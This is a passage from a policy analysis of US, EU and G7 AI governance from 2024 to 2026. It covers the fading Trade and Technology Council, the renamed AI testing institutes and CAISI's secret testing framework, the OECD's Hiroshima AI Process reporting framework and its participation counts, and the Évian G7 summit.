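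The purpose of this standards work is ambiguous. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed "position the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" among its aims. Slides by Schlenoff, a NIST official, quote IBM's more diplomatic argument that the government should keep using the framework to bring allies' AI policies closer to its own. A good draft standard could serve either aim. Foreign experts can amend or reject the draft in committee, so they have more say over it than over the AI RMF.

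### How the Trade and Technology Council faded

By March 2025, EU and US ministers had not held the TTC meeting due in late 2024 or early 2025, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). Their last TTC meeting had been in Leuven in April 2024. Much of the period in which the next one was due fell before Trump took office.

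PISM thought the council would most likely stop operating without being formally abolished. Abolition would require an official step by one side, and the council mattered too little to Trump, and had too little public visibility, to be worth the effort. PISM's second scenario was a smaller council that dealt with uncontroversial subjects such as supply chains.

The joint trade statement of 21 August 2025 fits the first prediction. In it, the EU and the United States set out a framework on tariffs and other trade matters, but they gave the TTC no part in carrying it out and did not revive the AI roadmap. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The two sides also planned to recognise each other's car standards, the kind of arrangement that AI governance lacks.

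There is good evidence that the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was already losing momentum before the 2025 shift in US policy. In *Adaptation or Atrophy*, a mid-2024 paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Brattberg (2024) expected the council to "linger" until the US election with much less activity. He thought that even a second Biden administration might cut the number of working groups and ministerial meetings, concentrate on economic security, and move more of the work to the G7 or to arrangements with Japan and the United Kingdom. PISM adds that some Democrats considered the TTC inefficient and that observers expected a review if Kamala Harris won.

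A review or a smaller council would not have ended the TTC, and the European Commission wanted to continue. Brattberg described a "serious risk" that a Trump administration would abandon the TTC as a relic of the Biden era. Trump's election probably ended a council that was already in decline. The roadmap's hub of metrics and risk tracker were already behind in April 2024, before the election. The most useful result, the joint vocabulary, already existed and did not depend on further meetings.

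The newest transatlantic forum, Pax Silica, has a different purpose, which is to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The US State Department leads the group, and the EU joined in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners, among them Germany and the Netherlands, brought it to 24 signatories. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of what the Brookings analysis calls a "pro-growth" approach to AI. A shared supply chain can give governments a reason to cooperate on standards, but it does not help a company work out whether a risk assessment made for one government will satisfy another.

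### Bilateral agreements and the renamed network

Brattberg had expected some technical cooperation on digital matters to survive even under Trump, because the United States would face the same problems as its partners. It did, though mostly outside the EU relationship. In 2025 the United States signed memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals with the United Kingdom (18 September), Japan (28 October) and Korea (29 October).

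The AI clauses of all three deals connect CAISI with the partner's own AI institute. They set out plans for joint work on measuring AI models, developing standards for them and understanding what the most advanced models can do. This takes over part of what the TTC roadmap was supposed to deliver. However, the clauses are about measurement, which is separate from matching one country's legal duties to another's. The EU, which has the most extensive AI law of any American partner, has no equivalent deal.

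The memoranda are not binding either. In December 2025 the United States paused its memorandum with Britain because of disagreements over trade. The British and American institutes had worked together before the memorandum, so the pause did not necessarily stop their scientists from talking. But it showed that evaluation work can become a bargaining chip when it is bundled with tariffs and food standards.

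The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the wider group of government testers, also continued. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The United States remained a member.

Other bodies had also removed "safety" from their names. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the American institute dropped the word in June. In May 2026 NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations founded under Biden, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reports that its new goals include innovation and adoption, while its six task groups concentrate on measurement science and evaluation. The loss of the word matters little for interoperability if the testers still compare methods. The international network's new name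 arguably describes the testers' work better, and it probably made membership easier for an administration that disliked the old one.

### CAISI's tests and access to new models

CAISI's early work followed the mandate Lutnick had given it. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. It also widened its access to American companies in May 2026, when it announced agreements on pre-deployment testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

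A month later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up another channel. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, the government uses a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and NIST only has to be consulted. This is a strange choice for an access scheme, given that NIST houses the government's own model evaluators.

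Accounts differ on whether the order concerns testing. Tanner and colleagues find no direct mention of testing, and no stated purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as directing agencies to develop "evaluation frameworks for advanced AI systems". In practice, testing seems to have become part of the scheme. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. NIST therefore probably has a larger role than the order suggests.

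The size of the shift is hard to establish because the government has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. Officials completed it in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not released it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its point deserves attention because a company that depends on government goodwill may find it hard to refuse to take part. Foreign governments cannot compare their own procedures with an unpublished framework, so a crosswalk is not possible.

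CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less open. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

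According to Reuters, the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. The critics' concern matters more to foreign partners, who can use an American test result if they see the method and trust that nobody has edited the conclusion, and a larger budget would not give them either.

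Access to the models is another obstacle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in June 2026 the government used export controls to stop "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using Anthropic's newest models. That wording excluded government scientists in London and Seoul as well as rivals in Beijing. Some accounts trace the decision to Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The blanket ban did not last, and Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on general release in November.

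*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes the June order and the export controls as signs of a lasting change, in which decisions about access are moving from open politics to national security. The unpublished framework may add to this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the institutes in the international network could still agree on how to run a test, but those outside the United States might have to wait for an American model's public release before running it.

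## Company reporting and G7 declarations, February 2025 to December 2026

The HAIP Reporting Framework, the OECD's questionnaire on how organisations apply the HAIP Code of Conduct, opened on 7 February 2025, four days before Vance's speech in Paris. Six large American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) had already committed to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All six published reports after the speech, including Amazon in October, three months after the AI Action Plan criticised "codes of conduct".

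### How the reporting works

In March 2024 the G7 asked for a way to monitor the Code, and the OECD helped draft a questionnaire. The OECD tested the draft with 20 organisations from 9 July to 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The organisations came from ten countries and included model developers, start-ups, research institutes and auditing firms. The countries included the United States and Britain but not France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency that year.

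The questions cover the Code's 11 actions under seven themes, listed in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Four themes deal with how an organisation finds risks, manages them, reports on its systems and governs itself, including after incidents. The other three are content provenance, research and investment, and "advancing human and global interests".

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to be based in an eligible jurisdiction, answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate and report again at least once a year. The OECD's staff check the jurisdiction, the completeness of the answers and whether the links work, but they do not assess the substance. If a company writes that it tests every model to see whether it helps with biological weapons, the staff check that the link to its testing policy opens, but not that the tests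 took place.

The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. It may delist an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to its report. The threat of delisting is a modest deterrent, because someone outside the OECD would usually have to discover the problem. The OECD also warns that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", and regulators have no duty to accept a report.

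### The first round of reports

Published counts of the first round differ mainly because they refer to different dates. The OECD's list shows 19 reports by 23 April 2025, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and a small American research and education firm, West Lake. A twentieth, from the Canadian company TELUS Digital, followed in May. Five more, from Amazon, Hitachi, Infosys, the Japanese firm ABEJA and the Danish firm Milestone, brought the total to 25 between October and December, and it was unchanged in May 2026.

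The OECD's September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 organisations, according to its abstract. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now states that the analysis covered 25 reports, which cannot be right because five of them did not exist at the time.

The analysis was mostly favourable. Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools, according to EACCNY's summary, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure, and that companies often named EU legislation as an influence on their governance. A company that describes its EU compliance work in a G7 report is using the same work for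 both, which is roughly what interoperability was meant to allow.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review published by Brookings, found that the flexible format let very different organisations take part and brought them internal benefits, but limited how far readers could compare their reports. Its appendix lists ABEJA's report at 10 pages, Hitachi's at 18 and Amazon's at 23. A corporate customer choosing between two suppliers would have had to read both reports and guess whether a supplier lacked a practice or just hadn't mentioned it.

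Companies had their own reasons to publish, and these depend little on who is president of the United States. The OECD interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report and identified five audiences they were writing for, including international bodies and policymakers. Reporting also takes little work for a large company that has already written most of the material for other purposes, so the American reports are weak evidence of commitment to the Code, though better evidence that the US government did not stop its companies from taking part.

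### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. Model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI can focus on the questions relevant to their role (OECD, 2026). The questionnaire also now covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

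The tick-boxes make it possible to count the practices organisations report, which could not be done reliably from the essays of 2025. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. All of these figures are self-reported.

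The OECD aimed the revision at small and medium-sized firms. The framework had been designed to monitor the developers of the most advanced models, but it was becoming a way for much smaller companies to reassure their customers. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, argued in its press release that letting more kinds of organisation demonstrate their practices would help AI adoption across sectors and firms of all sizes. In 2025, G7 leaders had already described trust as especially important for smaller firms that deploy powerful technologies, and G7 ministers had asked the OECD to make participation easier and help readers understand the reports.

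In June 2026, the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act as adopted, a comparison that NIST's list of crosswalks still lacks. The results appear in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements in the Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Of these, 58% are strongly or partly aligned with the EU text, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire. A company that already complies with EU law can therefore reuse much of its evidence in a HAIP report, but a HAIP report does not fulfil any EU duty.

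### Participation in 2026

On 29 May 2026, the day after the launch, the G7's digital ministers welcomed "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the reporting. The OECD had published no new report for five months, but the ministers could cite the five reports from late 2025 and pledges from more than 50 organisations to use the new version.

The pledges were a poor guide to which organisations would report. Of the roughly 55 organisations that the OECD named in May as having pledged, about 20 had a version 2.0 report on its site by the end of November, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but had not reported. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list of pledges.

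The OECD had set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review. It counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, so at most 31 arrived in time, and it has since given 15 January 2027 as the date for inclusion. Four more appeared in November. Sorted by country, the list looks like this:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Version 2.0 reports by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
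| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The total rose by 40%, and the whole net increase came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Excluding French reports, the total was 25 in both years. Participation did broaden to other kinds of organisation, with newcomers including the Paris transport operator RATP and the legal research company Jus Mundi, neither of which is a frontier AI developer. But describing participation as "significantly broader" was premature in May and is only partly accurate now, as two G7 members still have no reporting organisation.

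The American figure is the more telling one here. It did not fall after the Action Plan, although it did not grow either.

### What the G7 wrote about the reporting

*Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), helps readers compare the 2024 declarations with the later ones.

| Meeting | What the G7 agreed on company reporting |
|---|---|
| Trento, March 2024 (ministers) | To develop tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code |
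| Apulia, June 2024 (leaders) | To develop the Reporting Framework with the OECD |
| Cernobbio, October 2024 (ministers) | To take it forward after reviewing the pilot |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 (leaders) | To raise awareness of it, as part of a plan for AI adoption |
| Montréal, December 2025 (ministers) | To recognise its role in user trust, and ask the OECD to make it easier to join and understand |
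| Paris, May 2026 (ministers) | To commend the revised version and help spread it |

The last two matter most for judging American policy, because they came after the Action Plan criticised codes of conduct. In Montréal the United States joined the other G7 (2025) ministers in recognising "the role of the Code of Conduct Reporting Framework". It went further in Paris, when it and the other G7 (2026) ministers called the framework "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together.

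These texts were easy to sign because they place no duty on any government. They call for voluntary action by companies and a website run by the OECD. CAIDP objected to this approach before Kananaskis, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. Still, if the US administration had wanted to end the Hiroshima process, it could have refused the paragraphs, as it refused the whole statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

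The G7's vocabulary changed more than its policy. In April 2023 the ministers stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", a phrase that appears in none of the three later declarations. The leaders at Kananaskis did not use the word, and the ministers in Montréal used "interoperable" only to describe privacy technologies. The ministers in Paris wrote instead of "coherence" across approaches to assessing and reporting risk, and "comparability" of risk assessment frameworks. The OECD's press release for version 2.0 still gives interoperability as an aim.

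The word "safe" also disappeared from the ministers' wording. On 28 May 2026 the OECD wrote of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the usual formula of 2023 and 2024. A day later, in the same city, the ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI".

### Why the wording changed

American pressure is the obvious explanation. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, considers it the chief cause of a wider retreat and notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the Kananaskis statement. He suggests that other leaders may have avoided subjects likely to annoy Trump. He also quotes Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, who said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House. The new administration therefore had another reason to dislike the code.

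According to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, US reservations weakened the Paris text's passage on the sustainability of data centres. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted to go further but called it "a huge step" that the Americans had agreed to discuss the matter. The article mentions no such dispute over AI risk or company reporting.

The hosts had their own priorities. Canada focused its presidency on helping small firms adopt AI, and the G7 (2025) leaders' statement describes the Hiroshima process mainly as a way to win customers' trust. France had changed its position on regulation well before Trump's return. Kraus points out that in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, 18 months after it had proposed regulating them.

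A third explanation is that nearly everyone had turned to adoption and competition. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) describe Kananaskis as one of many examples of this shift, along with the EU's withdrawal of its AI liability directive and the AI plans of Britain and the EU. They suspect that fast progress in AI pushed governments to compete for its benefits.

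The shift toward AI adoption and the hosts' choices seem to explain most of the change of subject. American pressure is a more likely cause of the loss of "safe", since the administration had just removed "safety" from its own institute's name, though Britain had done the same. It is a poor explanation for the loss of "interoperability", because the Action Plan does not object to the idea and American companies would gain from it. The Paris ministers also wrote openly about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the leaders at Kananaskis had not. That passage would be hard to explain if Washington had been vetoing all talk of risk.

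The Paris text returned to part of the original task. Under the French presidency, the ministers planned discussions with members of the International Network and the OECD on making risk assessment frameworks comparable, which is closer to the work of producing a crosswalk than anything in the Canadian texts.

### The Évian summit

When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, they faced a more urgent problem, the US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had taken the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide after the order of 12 June. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the company did not believe that the security issue raised by the government justified taking them offline. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials now recognised the dangers of such models, but called the response "strictly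 nationalist".

At the opening dinner, several delegations raised with Commerce Secretary Lutnick the idea of letting "trusted partners" keep access to the most advanced American models despite the ban, diplomatic sources told Reuters (The Star, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). These partners could be countries or companies, and they could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The leaders did not put the scheme in writing. Macron expected progress within weeks, and the ban later ended.

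At a working lunch on the last day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition, and that no binding commitments followed. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Trump and his officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate standards. This was a notable change for an administration that had spent the previous year warning against international AI governance, though American leadership fits its stated aim of dominating AI standards.

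Two weeks later Altman gave more detail in an op-ed, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This would amount to harmonisation, since countries would accept common rules to get the models. It might work better than a voluntary questionnaire because access is very valuable, but the country controlling access would have most of the say over the rules. An analysis from Brookings advised the G7 to accept the offer only if governments and civil society helped to set the standards and the results were enforceable.

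The leaders committed to much less in writing. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to continue discussing the risks and opportunities of frontier models, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". They did not mention the Hiroshima process in that statement or in their call for protecting minors online, although their ministers had praised it less than three weeks earlier.

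In their call on minors at Évian, the G7 leaders observed that research and policymaking benefit from "common standards in assessments methodologies" that help "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". They promised to support that research with others. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the first phrase and writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to such standards for AI models, but they did not agree on common standards for testing frontier models.

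The US government was putting more effort into Pax Silica, its own supply-chain group, which it enlarged the same month. Pax Silica gives its members a place in the supply of chips and models, while companies that take part in the Hiroshima process get a page on the OECD's website.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which the Paris ministers welcomed. So far it has only had to accept what Canada and France proposed on company reporting. As host it will set the agenda, and the OECD will probably publish its next analysis of the reports during the US presidency. If the United States leaves company reporting out of its own declarations, the OECD can still run the questionnaire, but without the political backing that the last three presidencies gave it.
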